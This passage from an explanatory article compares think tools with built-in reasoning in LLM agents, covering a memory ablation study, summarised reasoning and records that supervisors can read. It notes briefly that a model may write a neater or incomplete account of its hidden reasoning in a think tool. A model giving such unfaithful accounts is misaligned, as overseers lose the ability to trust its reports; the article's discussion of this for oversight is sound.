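Skipping tools was often the right choice. In competition math, the orchestrator stopped using them when it could reason, and its success rate nearly tripled. Once it was reasoning, adding reasoning to the sub-agents made very little difference. This could be because the second round of reasoning mostly repeats the first, though the sub-agents also had simpler jobs that may not have needed it. Switching on reasoning for the orchestrator added an average of only 0.6 seconds per question, because it then made fewer calls, compared with 6.1 seconds for the sub-agents.

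One result in the same study favors added notes. The system kept a written memory of the orchestrator's opening analysis of the question, its goals and a short summary of each completed step, and showed this to the orchestrator at every turn. When Żywot and colleagues removed the memory but left the orchestrator's reasoning on, the success rate in competition math fell from 55.0% to 36.7% (from 33 to 22 of 60 problems). It also fell from 58.6% to 50.5% on the science questions, but rose from 14.0% to 18.0% on multi-step lookup.

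Żywot and colleagues conclude that accumulated context is essential for long chains of reasoning. But the orchestrator used no tools on the math problems, so the memory held no tool results and must have contained little besides the opening analysis. Without the memory, the system scored 36.7%, the same as a single Qwen3-8B with built-in reasoning and no tools. The gain from memory may therefore have come from the opening analysis, either because its content was useful or because the model worked on the problem twice. Replacing the analysis with filler, or with an analysis of another problem, would distinguish between these explanations.

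This result comes from one small model from 2025, and the gain in math is only slightly larger than its margin of error (about 17 points, ignoring that both versions attempted the same problems). It is still a reason not to assume that built-in reasoning makes all added notes useless.

### A record that people can read

The best remaining argument for a think tool is that people can read what the model writes in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS, but Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original text. On the newest models, the summary is also off by default, but developers still pay for all the reasoning.

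This is the main reason Bhave gives for installing the sequential thinking server. Bhave likes the tool, but estimates that Claude's built-in reasoning already handles 80% of what people would use it for, and advises most people with short, simple sessions not to bother with it.

Developers who use Anthropic's interface directly can request summaries of Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning, so Bhave is wrong that there is no other way to see it, though some finished products may not offer the option. Anthropic is also testing a setting that returns only the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls. One of its examples reads, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." A few lines like that may be more useful to someone supervising an agent than a long list of numbered thoughts.

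A think tool preserves the model's exact words, which a summary of its hidden reasoning doesn't. But a model with built-in reasoning may reach its decision in hidden reasoning and then write a neater or incomplete version in the tool. A summary is based on the hidden reasoning, though the model that writes it could also omit something important. Neither record proves why the agent acted as it did, but either can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

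Several recent Claude models can refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. Developers who want to see that reasoning would be safer asking for a record of the work, such as the options considered, the evidence found and the reason for the choice.

A think tool could also preserve conclusions from one turn to the next, as a model would need to do in Hangman. This is less necessary with newer Claude models, because Anthropic keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context for Claude Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher. It drops that reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. The application still has to send the reasoning back unchanged, so a separate note could help in applications that don't.

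The case for added notes is stronger for models that lack built-in reasoning or have it switched off. Meincke and colleagues found their clearest gains in such models, and Moghe and Chin's puzzle-solving agent did better with a think tool when its built-in reasoning was off. The written plan that Fan and colleagues tested likewise raised the success rate of only their weakest model. Some models have built-in reasoning but can't use it in the middle of a task. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, can reason before it responds but not between tool calls, the same limitation that the think tool addressed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
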